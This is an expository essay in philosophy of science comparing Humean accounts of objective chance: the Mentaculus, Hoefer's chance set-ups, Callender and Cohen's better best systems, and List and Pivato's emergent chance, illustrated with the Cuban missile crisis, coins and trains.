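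An election is harder because "election" is not a term in physics. Albert doesn't think anyone could define one in terms of particles. He assumes only that if two possible worlds differ in who wins, they also differ physically. He then imagines a computer of unlimited power that takes a microstate, calculates what follows and displays the result as a virtual scene. A simulated person looks around and writes down how things turned out. This procedure could sort microstates by who wins an election, whether a dinner party succeeds or whether a war breaks out.

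To find a candidate's chance of winning a week before the vote, we would take every microstate compatible with the world's macrostate on that day and with the low-entropy beginning, and run each forward. If she wins in 70% of these microstates, measured by volume, her chance is 70%. In a landslide, nearly all the microstates would lead to the same winner. In a close race, small differences in the brains of undecided voters, or in the weather on polling day, could lead to different winners.

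The Cuban missile crisis works in the same way. Suppose we divide the microstates allowed on 16 October 1962 into 10,000 portions of equal volume. Suppose also, to match the invented numbers used earlier for Lewis's branching futures, that Soviet forces shoot down an American spy plane in 2,000 of them, and that 600 of these lead to war by the end of the month. Of the other 8,000 portions, 400 lead to war. The chance of war is therefore 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. Once Soviet forces have shot down a plane, the new macrostate rules out the other 8,000 portions, and the chance rises to 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. Lewis's chancy laws gave the same chances, but here every microstate leads inevitably to either war or peace.

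Many people will feel that this isn't really chance. In *Chance and Determinism*, Emery points out that if one horse is already certain to win the Kentucky Derby, it sounds wrong to add that another horse has a 50% chance of winning. Emery also notes that more and more philosophers accept such chances. Someone who knew the exact microstate should ignore the 50%, just as the owner of a reliable crystal ball should ignore the chance of heads. But Lewis treated the complete history of the world as admissible evidence, and under deterministic laws that history would be enough to settle the race. A defender of the Mentaculus therefore has to count as admissible only what the macrostates reveal about the past.

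This makes the chance depend on what goes into a macrostate. Chen points out that the boundaries between macrostates are vague until someone chooses how finely to divide phase space and which microstates to count as alike. For melting ice, any sensible choice gives practically the same answer. But if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, has privately decided to withdraw the missiles, a macrostate detailed enough to register this decision in his brain might make war very unlikely, while a coarser one might leave the chance at 10%. Albert and Loewer therefore have to choose a level of detail, even though they don't need a class of similar crises.

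### Why nothing is left out

Albert points out that the laws of motion and the distribution together assign a probability to every proposition about the physical world. In this chapter, which is also the opening essay of his book *After Physics*, he presents that as a reason to take the distribution seriously as a complete theory of the world. Loewer continued the programme in *The Mentaculus Vision* (2020).

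The coin tossed once and then melted down had a chance of landing heads, and so did each slot of the only 43-slot roulette wheel ever built. The chance of the missile crisis comes in the same way from the macrostate of the world in October 1962 and a distribution in the best system. That distribution belongs to the best system mainly because it summarises the behaviour of ice, gases and similar things, so the crisis can have a chance even if nothing else like it ever occurs.

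We can't calculate such chances, and Albert says the same about a much less dramatic case, the births recorded in London from 1623 onwards. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that boys had outnumbered girls 82 years in a row. If each year had a 50% chance of producing more boys, the chance of this would be about 2 in 10^25. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that even a complete physical account of every conception would leave this looking like a gigantic coincidence. The biologist R. A. Fisher had a better explanation. Natural selection favours whichever sex is scarcer at maturity, so if boys die younger, more of them will be born.

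Albert thinks that Fisher's explanation and the physics fit together. We start with the uniform distribution over the possible beginnings and carry it forward to the end of 1623. We then keep only the microstates in which there is an Earth with human beings, cities and the other things a biologist would take for granted. On this view, Fisher's argument is a reason to think that most of what remains contains a long run of years with more boys than girls. Albert calls the actual calculation "plainly, permanently, out of the question", but he thinks the probability exists.

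Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, discuss the worry that laws about populations or economies can seem to require an extravagant conspiracy among particles, since the laws governing particles don't refer to babies or money. This approach is attractive because no conspiracy is needed if the distribution makes the regularity likely.

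The evidence that the distribution applies to more than heat comes from modest cases. Albert mentions dust specks jerking about as air molecules hit them, and pencils falling over after being balanced on their points. Physicists can predict the statistics of both from the same distribution that explains why ice melts, although the jerks and falls depend on different features of it. This is good evidence that the distribution isn't just a device for predicting temperatures, but it doesn't show that the distribution also works for events as different from falling pencils as wars.

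### Would another distribution fit better?

The universe began in one microstate. A distribution concentrated tightly around that microstate would give what happened a much higher probability than the uniform distribution does. If fit counts in favour of a system, why should the best system use the uniform distribution?

A system has to specify where it concentrates the probability. Suppose we divide the region allowed by the past hypothesis into two halves of equal volume. Using only the half that contains the true starting point doubles the fit. On the Minimum Description Length measure, this saves one bit, but specifying the half takes about one bit. The same is true of each further halving, so there is no overall gain unless the smaller region has an unusually short description. The low-entropy beginning is such a region, since it is minute compared with the whole of phase space but takes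 only one sentence to describe.

A special clause about a single event is no more justified here than on Lewis's account. If the chance of war in October 1962 was 10%, ruling the war out would improve fit by only about 0.15 of a bit, and any clause about Cuba would take more than that to state. Other measures would give different figures, but any standard that gives real weight to simplicity should exclude a distribution tailored to the actual starting point.

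Frigg (2008), in *Chance in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, formulated Loewer's proposal precisely, raised two fundamental objections to it, and concluded that Loewer could overcome them only by treating the probabilities as matters of knowledge rather than of objective chance. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, later defended objective Humean chances in deterministic physics, using their own theory of chance. So Frigg's earlier objections are not a general case against Humean chance under determinism.

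### Agreement about ice, disagreement about war

A simple rival distribution can predict the behavior of ice just as well and still give very different chances to human affairs. If we return to the 10,000 portions and give ten times as much weight to the 1,000 that lead to war, the chance of war rises from 10% to 10,000 out of 19,000, or about 53%. Yet no event's chance can rise more than tenfold under this change. The chance that the gram of ice grows in warm water was so small that multiplying it by ten makes no practical difference. Thermodynamics involves chances extremely close to 0 or 1, so we can't use it to distinguish these distributions.

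Weslake uses a more general version of this idea, which Albert had suggested to the philosopher Craig Callender. It replaces the uniform distribution with the set of all distributions that yield the same laws of thermodynamics. The resulting system matches the Mentaculus on heat and gases, but usually gives no definite chance to anything else. Weslake thinks we have no reason to prefer the Mentaculus, since nobody has tested the two systems where they differ. He considers the gaps an advantage because they occur where we lack evidence. He also quotes Callender's remark that outside thermodynamics there is "simply not a shred of evidence" for the Mentaculus probabilities.

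Albert's examples of pencils and dust specks narrow the choice, because some distributions that make the same predictions about melting ice would make wrong ones about how pencils fall and dust specks jerk. The examples don't rule out the distribution that favours war, because it could leave the statistics of pencils almost unchanged.

A better Humean reply is that systems compete to describe the whole mosaic, not just the parts that people have tested. A system that favours the microstates that lead to war needs a clause to pick them out, which would be enormously long in the language of physics. A system that leaves the chance of war open is weaker than one that provides it. The uniform distribution therefore has the advantage in simplicity and strength, provided that its chances fit reasonably well. Nobody knows whether they do in human affairs, because nobody can calculate them.

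One of Albert's own examples shows how much of this is still unproven. Without the past hypothesis, the statistical postulate makes a spatula as likely to be in the bathroom as in an equally large kitchen. Albert argues that the past hypothesis corrects this, because in a world with our sort of history, people who want spatulas in kitchen drawers put them there. Weslake replies by imagining powerful aliens who move spatulas into bathrooms without leaving any visible trace. This story is compatible with both a low-entropy beginning and everything we can observe today. We rightly think it improbable, but nobody has shown that the Mentaculus makes it improbable. Weslake grants that ordinary inferences about spatulas may need the past hypothesis, but he sees no evidence that it is enough to support them.

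The statistical postulate also has more cautious readings. As Weslake interprets him, Winsberg thinks the postulate's success may support it only as a rule of inference for creatures who can't know microstates, not as a truth about the world. Chen describes an alternative postulate on which the universe's first microstate was only typical of its macrostate. The same microstates are typical under many different distributions, so this weaker claim can explain why ice melts without having to give the missile crisis any particular chance.

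### Physics and the other sciences

Weslake calls the view that all higher-level laws and chances come from the Mentaculus "statistical mechanical imperialism". As he reconstructs the argument for it, the Mentaculus succeeds in thermodynamics, so we should believe what it implies there, and since it also assigns a probability to everything else, we should believe those probabilities too. Weslake considers the last step the weakest, because thermodynamic properties are a tiny part of what the system covers, and success with them doesn't confirm all its other implications.

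Loewer thinks we can't accept the system for melting ice but reject it for elections. Weslake quotes him as arguing that any other objective probabilities must either follow from the Mentaculus or conflict with it, and that a conflict would threaten its explanation of thermodynamics. Weslake avoids this conclusion by using the weaker system with a set of distributions, which still explains why ice melts without committing us to anything about elections.

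Callender and Cohen doubt that the probabilities of physics and those of other sciences will match. As Weslake explains their view, ecologists and economists use variables unlike positions and momenta. Some of these variables may also cover an open-ended variety of physical things. Money can be silver, paper or an entry in a computer, and there may be no definite region of phase space that contains all and only the microstates in which someone is rich. Albert's imaginary inspector is meant to address this problem, but an inspector can sort cases only as consistently as people do.

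If the two sets of probabilities did conflict, Weslake thinks we should use those from the special science, because its observed regularities are evidence about the universe's initial state, just as melting ice is. If the Mentaculus assigned an even chance to there being more boys than girls in London each year, the parish records would be a much better guide. Albert would say that either the physical theory or the biological explanation was wrong. But if errors like this were common and systematic, the uniform distribution would fit the mosaic badly, and a better one would replace it in the best system. The imperialist therefore has a way to correct the chances of events that happen often, as long as a reasonably simple correction exists.

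Loewer and Albert judge a system's strength partly by how useful it is, and the laws of biology and economics are extremely useful to us. Frisch argues in *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann* that if usefulness counts, those laws belong in the best system alongside the laws of physics. Albert and Loewer can reply that they would be redundant if the Mentaculus already implies them, but a derivation that nobody can carry out is of little use. Critics who go further and give each science its own best system no longer need physics to provide every chance.

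The mosaic does little to correct a mistaken chance for a one-off event. Suppose one system gives the missile crisis a 10% chance of ending in war and another gives it 50%. The first system fits the peaceful outcome better by a factor of only 1.8, or less than one bit. If the Mentaculus gives war a 10% chance, the support for that number comes almost entirely from ice, gases, pencils and whatever else the distribution summarises well.

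## Hoefer: chances exist only where set-ups show stable patterns

Carl Hoefer doubts that every physical event has a chance. On his account, chances belong to the outcomes of chance set-ups, well-defined kinds of situation such as a fair coin toss. A set-up has chances if its outcomes form a stable pattern over the whole of history, or if it closely resembles other set-ups whose outcomes do. Hoefer agrees with Lewis that the mosaic determines all the chances, but he doesn't think chances have to follow from laws of nature, derive from physics or change with time.

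Hoefer asks believers in propensities how a world in which some outcome has a chance of 0.4 differs from one in which its chance is 0.55. They can't answer that the outcome is more frequent in the second world, because they think either chance is compatible with any frequency. Hoefer can answer that the two worlds contain different patterns of events. His 2019 book *Chance in the World* defends this view. ICREA, the Catalan research institution where he works, describes chances on his account as "pattern-facts". An event that belongs to no pattern therefore probably has no objective chance.

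### A best system of chances alone

Lewis's single competition for laws and chances yields no chances in lotteries or card games if the laws are deterministic, as they may be for all we know. Hoefer calls this a disastrous feature and thinks any theory that leaves the existence of such chances in doubt must be mistaken. He also wants to include the chance of a heavy smoker getting lung cancer and the chance of being struck by lightning in Florida, and he sees no reason to require that physics imply these numbers for them to be objective.

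Hoefer therefore proposes a separate competition for chances and leaves open what laws are. The competing systems' rules can mention coins and trains as well as particles. A system is stronger if its chances cover more kinds of phenomena, and simpler if it unifies them neatly and people can use it. Fit still matters, but simplicity matters less than it did for Lewis, so a system that covers coins and diseases beats a shorter, tidier one that covers only coins.

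Frigg and Hoefer illustrate the competition between systems with a world that contains only 10 coin tosses, 20 throws of a die and 50 spins of a roulette wheel, all with the usual sort of results. A system with one rule for all three devices (say, that each of n equal outcomes has a chance of 1/n) beats a system with three separate rules. The system with three rules beats one with only a single rule about coins and dice, because that rule leaves out most of the events.

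Frigg and Hoefer also count ease of derivation as a kind of simplicity. Suppose quantum mechanics implies a chance for heads, but only an unlimited intelligence could work it out. Adding the rule that heads has a chance of ½ makes the system one line longer and far easier to use. They point out that nobody has yet deduced a single biological probability from quantum theory, so such rules avoid a great deal of derivation.

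"Best" therefore means best for creatures like us. Lewis tried to keep human needs out of his standards, and Hoefer admits that his chances are more centred on the people who use them. But people's needs only help determine which questions the system covers, and how often heavy smokers get lung cancer is still a fact about the mosaic.

### Set-ups instead of times

Hoefer ties chances to set-ups instead of dates, so their basic form is P(A given S), where A is an outcome and S is the set-up. If you tossed a fair coin at noon yesterday, the chance of heads on that toss was ½ and still is. If you saw it land tails, you have inadmissible evidence and should ignore the chance. If a friend tossed it and wrote the result on a slip of paper that you haven't read, you should be 50% confident of heads. You could reasonably bet either way, as long as your friend, who knows the result, doesn't choose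 the side.

Hoefer takes from the philosopher Alan Hájek an example that shows how much depends on the set-up. The chance of heads, given that you toss a fair coin, is ½. But what is the chance that you toss the coin at all? Typically there isn't one. The textbook formula for conditional probability is

P(heads given toss) = P(heads and toss) / P(toss),

and here neither quantity on the right exists, although the one on the left does. Hoefer therefore treats conditional chances as basic.

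This would affect the earlier calculation for the missile crisis, which began with an invented 20% chance that Soviet forces would shoot down an American plane. On Hoefer's account, there is such a chance only if the shootdown came from a set-up with a stable pattern of outcomes. An officer's decision to fire a missile seems more like your decision to toss a coin than like the toss itself, so it may have no objective chance.

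Hoefer's treatment of evidence also removes the conflict between chance and determinism. Under deterministic laws, the complete history of the world determines the outcome, so Hoefer counts the history and the laws together as inadmissible. Frigg and Hoefer add that a chance rule applies at a particular level, so information about a coin's particles, combined with the laws of motion, is inadmissible for a rule about coins. In *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2024), Hoefer points out that coins and dice are arguably deterministic, or nearly so.

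### Roulette wheels and coins

Hoefer calls a device whose workings explain its statistics a "stochastic nomological machine". He is extending the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's term "nomological machine", a stable mechanism that generates a regularity, to cases where the regularity is a probability.

The slots of a roulette wheel have the same size and shape. The ball enters at a different point each time, with a slightly different speed and direction, and these tiny differences change which slot it lands in. Air currents and footsteps disturb it further. As we would therefore expect, the ball lands about equally often in every slot, in no particular order.

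This explanation assumes that the starting conditions and disturbances are well scattered. Hoefer's general form of the assumption, which he calls the Stochasticity Postulate, is that events at many scales, especially microscopic ones, look random and have a distribution that stays stable over time. The postulate concerns only the pattern of events, not what produces it, so a computer program that generates random-looking numbers by a fixed rule would satisfy it. If the postulate required the underlying processes to be chancy, Hoefer's definition of chance would be circular.

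In the mathematician Persi Diaconis's model of a coin toss, the coin's upward speed and rate of spin determine which side lands up. A coin that spins 20 times a second and stays in the air for half a second makes ten full turns and lands as it started. At 21 spins a second, it makes ten and a half turns and lands the other way up. On a graph of the two speeds, heads and tails form thin alternating bands. If people's tosses are spread across the bands without favouring either kind, about half land heads.

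A toss belongs to this set-up only if the coin is well balanced, rises at least a foot and turns over a good number of times, and the catcher isn't aiming for a particular result. Young children's tosses often don't count, because the coin turns over only once.

An engineer could also build a machine that tosses the coin almost identically every time, onto a soft surface, so that it nearly always lands heads. To make the chance of heads 0.9, the engineer would have to let in just enough vibration and wind. Hoefer expects such a machine to be hard to keep stable. The frequency of heads would drift towards 1 if the shielding worked too well and towards ½ if it let in too much disturbance. A radium atom, by contrast, has no moving parts and needs no shielding.

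Suppose somebody builds a wheel with 234 slots, spins it once and scraps it. Hoefer gives each slot a chance of 1/234, wherever the ball lands. As with Lewis's unobtainium, a general rule covers the rare case. The best system will contain the rule that each slot on a well-made wheel with N slots has a chance of 1/N, at least for a certain range of N. Hoefer suspects that this rule follows from a wider one about all symmetrical devices that amplify small differences.

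### Is the wheel's own structure enough?

The wheel's structure explains so much that the results of other wheels may seem irrelevant. *A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities* (Beisbart 2016) compares best-system chances with an older theory that ignores those results. In 1886 Johannes von Kries defined the probability of an outcome as the share of possible starting conditions that lead to it. (*Spielraum* here means a range of possibilities.) In the modern version that Beisbart discusses, an outcome has such a probability only if the starting conditions for the different outcomes are mixed so evenly that every small region contains the same proportions. The thin bands for the coin meet this condition. A range-based probability depends only on the device and the laws that govern it, so a wheel that mixes its outcomes in this way would have its chances even if no other wheel had ever existed.

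Best-system chances depend on events elsewhere, which Hoefer says we have to accept. Beisbart argues that a chance can disappear as a result. If people had tossed only a few coins in all of history, a rule about coins might add too little strength to be included in the best system. This is less likely under Hoefer's standards than under Lewis's, because under Hoefer's, covering another kind of phenomenon adds strength even if it has few instances.

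Beisbart also considers a world in which some coins have a range-based chance of heads of 0.5 and others 0.53. He thinks that neither a system that distinguishes the two sorts nor one that gives all coins the same chance is clearly better. That is plausible if there are few tosses. But if there are a million, half with each sort of coin, distinguishing them shortens the encoding of the outcomes by about 650 bits on the Minimum Description Length measure, which is probably much more than the extra clause adds.

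The range-based theory has a more serious problem. In a world with our coins and our laws, most of the actual tosses could happen to fall in the tails bands, so that only 20% land heads. The range-based chance of heads would still be ½, and anyone who bet accordingly would often lose money. To prevent this, Beisbart follows Michael Strevens and Marshall Abrams in requiring that the starting conditions be spread smoothly over neighbouring bands in almost all long series of actual tosses. The revised theory therefore gives coins no chances in the 20% world.

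Some coins are tossed too rarely for anyone to check this condition, so Beisbart, like Strevens, pools them with other sorts of coin. If there are still too few tosses, the tosses meet the condition trivially and the outcomes still have chances. This is close to Hoefer's treatment of gambling devices, and it explains more clearly why the outcomes of a wheel that is spun only once have chances. But it works only for systems that mix their outcomes finely, and nobody has shown that the possible beginnings of a war are mixed in this way. Hoefer also allows chances where there is no such mechanism.

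### Trains, cancer and the individual patient

Hoefer gives the example of his 9:37 train to work. He assumes that no machine-like structure produces regular arrival times, so whether the train has a chance of arriving within three minutes of schedule depends on the arrivals themselves. Suppose it arrives within that margin on 80% of mornings over its whole history. If the delays look random and follow a bell curve that stays the same for years, or shifts gradually, the train has about an 80% chance of being on time. If it is nearly always late on Fridays and on time on Mondays, and the pattern otherwise changes erratically, 80% is only a frequency, and someone who relied on it could be badly wrong for months.

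Medical statistics raise a different problem, because each patient belongs to many groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that 6 in 10,000 American women of a certain ethnicity develop breast cancer in the year they are 39. Among the third of them who have breast-fed for at least six months, the rate is 4 in 10,000, and among the rest it is 7 in 10,000. If all three rates are stable, Hoefer counts all three as chances. Mrs K, a 39-year-old of that ethnicity who has breast-fed for at least six months, then has a chance of 6 in 10,000 as a member of the whole group and 4 in 10,000 as a member of the breast-feeding group.

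A doctor who knows only her age should use the first number. A doctor who also knows that she breast-fed, and knows the rate for such women, should use the second, because this information is inadmissible with respect to the first. Hoefer thinks both chances are correct, although philosophers tend to assume that the more specific one shows that the general one is not objective. He also notes that cancer rates in Western countries rose during the twentieth century, so a chance of this kind probably has to vary with the date.

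This lets Hoefer accept several classes of similar cases for Mrs K, whereas a frequentist seems to need one correct class. Hoefer still excludes classes whose frequencies are unstable, and very small classes that no wider pattern supports.

Mrs K would most like to know her own chance of cancer, given everything about her, but Hoefer says she can't. One person's life doesn't contain enough events to form a pattern of cancers, so her personal chance would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps the physics of her particles. He thinks one can reasonably doubt that the best system implies such a chance, and nobody could know its value if it did. He writes that for science, social policy and personal planning, such individual chances "may as well not exist."

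### Which single events have chances

Hoefer allows chances for single events. A single case has a chance if its description falls within the domain of the best system, and every other case that fits the description has the same chance. Your next toss of a fair coin has a ½ chance of heads, as does the one after it. But the domain may be quite limited, and many propositions have no chance value at all.

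By this test, the coin tossed once and then melted down has a chance of landing heads, but there was probably no such thing as the chance that the missile crisis would end in war. There have been too few confrontations between nuclear powers to form a stable pattern, and we know of no mechanism that would turn microscopic differences in starting conditions into regular proportions of war and peace. A wider pattern might still cover the crisis, but someone would have to find it.

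Frigg and Hoefer list the chance that the global mean temperature will rise by more than two degrees by 2050 among the objective chances that have no obvious connection to fundamental laws. This is another event that can happen only once, and we have no records of similar planets. But in the same paper, they reject any system with many rules that apply only once or a few times, because nobody could show that its chances are a good guide to belief. The chance of warming therefore needs a rule with many instances, perhaps one about how often climate forecasts of a certain kind come true. They don't supply one, so it isn't clear that this chance exists on their own theory.

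### When the timetable beats the physics

Loewer and Albert would say that physics fills these gaps. Hoefer supposes, for the sake of argument, that the best system includes microscopic chances covering every physical process. He imagines a being of unlimited intelligence that uses the exact state of the region at six each morning to calculate the chance that the 9:37 train will be late. The answer is usually about 0.3. But over its whole history, the train is late on only 15% of mornings, in a stable pattern. The two chances are compatible because they belong to different set-ups. The chance of about 0.3 belongs to the exact physical state on a particular morning, and the chance of 0.15 belongs to an ordinary weekday.

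Hoefer argues that 0.15 could be a better guide to belief than the physical chance, although philosophers of science commonly favour the physical chance because it uses more information. The microscopic chances belong to the best system because they summarise microscopic events well across the whole mosaic. In microscopic terms, "the train is late" is a very long list of alternatives, each combining a vast number of events, and the mornings in question take up a tiny part of the mosaic. The microscopic chances can therefore be an excellent summary overall and still be wrong about such a small, oddly shaped sample.

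If the physical number does turn out to be wrong, people who rely on it will lose money. Someone who pays 30p each morning for a bet that returns £1 when the train is late will lose 15p a day on average. Hoefer thinks that the real chances, at any level, are the ones that can best guide belief, so here he counts the macroscopic chance as the real one. In his view, anyone who insists that the physical number must be the true one is imagining that laws bring events about, whereas for a Humean laws only describe events.

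The argument shows that such a conflict is possible, but not that it is likely. If the train had a 0.3 chance of being late each morning, independently of other mornings, the chance of 150 or fewer late trains in 1,000 would be about 2 in 10^28. The physical theory therefore implies that Hoefer's scenario is practically impossible, and anyone who observed it would have good reason to doubt the theory or the calculation.

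Hoefer's argument also depends on there being a long series of trains. A war that could break out only once has no stable frequency to compare with the probability from physics. We may still doubt that probability, since physics' success with microscopic events doesn't guarantee success with wars, but the argument doesn't provide a better one.

### Gases without the universe

Frigg and Hoefer also apply their account to statistical mechanics, the part of physics that Loewer and Albert start from. They consider ordinary systems, such as gases in containers and liquids in tanks, instead of the universe as a whole. Each gas starts in an exact microstate, which can be plotted as a point in phase space. A list of these points for all the gases in history would be far too long, so the best system describes them with a smooth distribution. If the points are spread fairly evenly, the uniform distribution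 summarizes them well, and the chance that a gas starts in a given region equals that region's share of the volume. If the points were all clustered in one small region, the uniform distribution would fit badly and the best system would not use it.

Gases with different numbers of particles have different phase spaces, and some numbers may be very rare. Frigg and Hoefer treat a gas with a rare number of particles like a die with an unusual number of faces, so it falls under the same rule as gases with common numbers.

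In the Mentaculus, the uniform distribution covers a single event, the beginning of the universe. Frigg and Hoefer find it conceptually problematic to postulate a probability distribution for something that happens only once. In their version, the distribution summarises the initial states of many gases. Concentrating the probability around one gas's initial microstate wouldn't improve the fit, because the distribution would then fit all the other gases badly. Their version also assigns a chance to ice melting without implying anything about elections.

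### How stable is stable enough?

"Stable" and "random-looking" are vague. Hoefer doesn't say how many years the train has to keep to its pattern, or how many Fridays can depart from it. He accepts that there is "no clear-cut, non-arbitrary line" between genuine chances and mere frequencies. He says that any description of what makes something a car would also be vague, but that cars still exist. He adds that Lewis's standards are no clearer, since Lewis never said whether a description of the world's exact starting state counts as one proposition or infinitely many.

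Frigg and Hoefer use the Principal Principle to limit the vagueness. If we interpret the standards so strictly that only particle physics has chances, we leave out numbers that clearly deserve to guide belief. If we interpret them so loosely that any odd collection of events has a chance, we can no longer justify relying on the numbers. (Hoefer's own justification is that, over many cases, the chance usually does better than any other fixed number.)

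This seems a good answer for the train. In a borderline case, everyone can agree about how often the train was late and disagree only about whether to call that frequency a chance. The label matters little, because a more stable pattern is safer to rely on, whatever we call it.

The comparison with a vague word like "car" works less well for rare events. A handful of cases can't show a stable pattern, so any chance has to come from similar set-ups, and "similar" is also vague. Hardly anyone would dispute which devices resemble the 234-slot wheel, and they all support a chance of 1/234. For the missile crisis, one class of similar crises could easily give 2% and another 30%. When we can't tell whether something is a car, we are at least looking at one vehicle, but here we wouldn't know which number to use. That is a good reason for Hoefer to leave the crisis outside the domain of chance.

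## Best systems for economics, history and other special sciences

Hoefer allows rules about trains and diseases into a single best system of chances. On Callender and Cohen's "better best system" account, ecology, economics and physics each have their own best system in their own vocabulary, and the laws of ecology don't have to follow from the laws of physics. If this works for ecology, it might also work for history, and a war could then have a chance even if physics doesn't assign it one.

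### Choosing the vocabulary first

Population ecology starts from Malthus's law,

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt),

where N₀ is the initial population, r is the growth rate and t is the time. A colony of 100 rabbits with a growth rate of 0.5 a year has about 272 rabbits after two years. Callender and Cohen compare this law to Newton's first law of motion. Both describe what happens when nothing interferes, and further laws explain the exceptions.

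Malthus's law is simple only in a language that has a word for rabbits. Lewis requires the best system to be stated in terms of natural properties such as mass and charge. In those terms, a definition of "rabbit" would be a gigantic list of particle arrangements, so his standards exclude the law.

Callender and Cohen think simplicity always depends on language in this way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first observed before a certain date, and blue otherwise. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. If "grue" and "bleen" are our basic words, "All emeralds are grue" is short, and "All emeralds are green" becomes a complicated statement with a date in it. Strength also depends on language, because what follows from a set of axioms depends on what the language can express. So there is no neutral way to compare systems that use different basic words.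 Lewis thought some properties are objectively privileged over others, but Callender and Cohen object that nobody could detect which ones. On their view, as Schwarz describes it, negatively charged particles objectively have no more in common than an electron, a goat and the Atlas mountains.

On this approach, we first choose a set of kinds, such as rabbits, foxes, births and deaths, and consider only the systems that use those kinds. We rank these systems by ecologists' standards of simplicity and strength. A generalisation is a law relative to those kinds if it appears in every system that ranks highest.

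Chances can come from the same competition. Suppose that some small rabbit colonies die out in a hard winter and others survive, though they are alike in everything ecologists record. A rule that gives colonies of fewer than ten rabbits a 20% chance of dying out might summarise these outcomes very well. It would then belong to the best system for ecology, even if the laws of physics are deterministic and contain no chances.

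Callender and Cohen expect the chances of different sciences to disagree. Physics covers far more events than ecology does, so its best system might be wrong about a few rabbits if that allows a simple account of why so many galaxies are elliptical. Loewer and Albert, whose Mentaculus gives every physical proposition a chance, would regard systematic disagreement as a sign of error, but Callender and Cohen regard it as normal. They argue that every science leaves some of the world's regularities unexplained. Physics may make steady population growth look like a coincidence, but ecology also makes the motions of the particles look like one, and it can't explain why rabbits fall down rather than up.

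Schwarz mentions a milder view, which he finds in Hoefer and Frisch, that there is one best system with partly independent branches. The choice between these views matters for history because in a single system, a rule about wars has to add enough to a summary of everything to justify the extra length, while in a system for wars alone, it only has to do better than other rules about wars.

### A vocabulary for every number

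The obvious objection is that this permits too many chances. Callender and Cohen accept that every way of dividing up the world has its own competition for best system, as long as we can make sense of simplicity and strength for it. Some of these vocabularies are absurd. Suppose a "crossing" is anything that is either a coin toss or the Cuban missile crisis, and a crossing "succeeds" if the toss lands heads or the crisis ends in war. About half of all crossings succeed, so the best system for crossings gives each of them a ½ chance of success. No rival system can give the crisis a different chance from the tosses, because the vocabulary has no word that separates them. Relative to this vocabulary, the crisis had a ½ chance of ending in war. If we use throws of a die instead and count a six as success, the chance of war is 1/6.

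Callender and Cohen would reply that nobody is interested in crossings. They say the same about the invented predicate F, which Lewis's natural properties were meant to exclude. They accept that "Everything is F" is the best system relative to F, but point out that we care about mass, charge and rabbits. They also deny that their view makes laws a matter of opinion. Once an ecologist has chosen her kinds, the mosaic determines the laws, and she can be wrong about them. Scientists can revise their kinds when others prove more useful, as they did when "temperature" came to mean something other than how hot a thing feels.

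For ecology this seems a good enough reply. Biologists have used the word "rabbit" in a great many successful predictions, and no one has a practical reason to replace it with something like "crossing". It is less convincing for the missile crisis. "Nuclear confrontation", "great-power crisis" and "dispute over a superpower's small ally" are all perfectly respectable terms, and an interest in any of them is reasonable. If they yield different chances, our interests don't tell us which to use. (This is a form of the reference class problem, the problem of choosing which similar cases to count.)

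Some philosophers doubt that the account is needed or complete. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that perverse predicates like F are less dangerous than Lewis thought, and that a Humean can deal with them without natural properties or a separate system for each vocabulary. This would remove one reason for the account, but the account would still be the easiest way for a Humean to find laws in ecology. Backmann and Reutlinger, in *Better Best Systems*, argue that it is at best an incomplete theory of the laws of the special sciences. One difficulty is that these laws usually have exceptions, while the laws in a best system are supposed to be true. Callender and Cohen suggest adding "other things being equal" to the laws, but admit that they have no analysis of what makes such a statement true. Laws that state chances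 avoid this difficulty, since a law that gives colonies a 20% chance of dying out allows for both survival and extinction.

### When two sciences disagree

Suppose that the best system for biology gives an event a chance of 0.25 and the best system for physics gives it a chance of 0.75. If chances are supposed to guide belief, how confident should we be that the event occurs?

Callender and Cohen think that we can often translate one description of a system into another and see which contains more information. In classical thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never falls, so a fall has a chance of 0. In statistical mechanics, which describes the same system in more detail, a fall has a tiny chance above 0. Someone who has the more detailed description should use it, just as a doctor who knows more about Mrs K should use the rate for the narrower group.

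If there is no translation, they admit that the conflict is real. They recommend treating it as uncertainty about which theory of chance applies and averaging the theories' probabilities, weighted by credence in each theory. With 60% credence in biology and 40% in physics, the event gets a probability of 45%.

This is the ordinary method for someone who doesn't know what the chance is, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of Callender and Cohen's account. They hold that both chances are real, each relative to its own vocabulary, so a person could know both systems perfectly and have nothing left to be uncertain about. They answer that scientists often face rival theories that give different chances, and that wishing for a single best system won't solve this problem. That is true of scientists who don't yet know the best system for their field, but it doesn't explain what the 60% would be a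 credence in once they knew it.

### Chances that appear at a higher level

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that the same world can be deterministic at one level of description and chancy at another. If so, there can be chances in ecology or history even if the particles underneath obey deterministic laws.

They represent a system by its possible states and histories, where a history gives the system's state at each moment. A history is deterministic if each initial stretch of it has only one possible continuation. To move to a higher level, they group the exact states into larger classes and treat each class as a single state. For example, many arrangements of molecules count as liquid water.

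In a small example like theirs, the exact state is a number, and the only law is that the number doubles at each step. A higher-level observer describes each state by the nearest whole number.

| Exact history | Higher-level history |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.8, 3.6, 7.2 | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| 1.1, 2.2, 4.4, 8.8 | 1, 2, 4, 9 |

The doubling law is deterministic, so 0.9 always leads to 7.2 and 1.1 always leads to 8.8. But 0.9 and 1.1 share the higher-level state 1, and their higher-level histories both begin 1, 2, 4. Someone who knows the complete higher-level history up to that point cannot tell whether the next state will be 7, 8 or 9.

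List and Pivato use this to separate chance from ignorance. Halfway through a recorded football match, you might be two-thirds confident that your team will win. If you knew the complete history of football up to now, you would know the result, so your two-thirds confidence reflects only missing information. But you could not know from that history who will win tomorrow's match. If a probability goes to 0 or 1 once we add the complete history at the relevant level, it was only a credence. The probability of 9 after 1, 2, 4 passes this test.

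Loewer and Hoefer protect higher-level chances by counting microscopic information as inadmissible. List and Pivato instead think it is a category mistake to ask for the chance of 9 given that the number started at 1.1, because the question mixes the languages of two levels, and there is no such starting event at the higher one.

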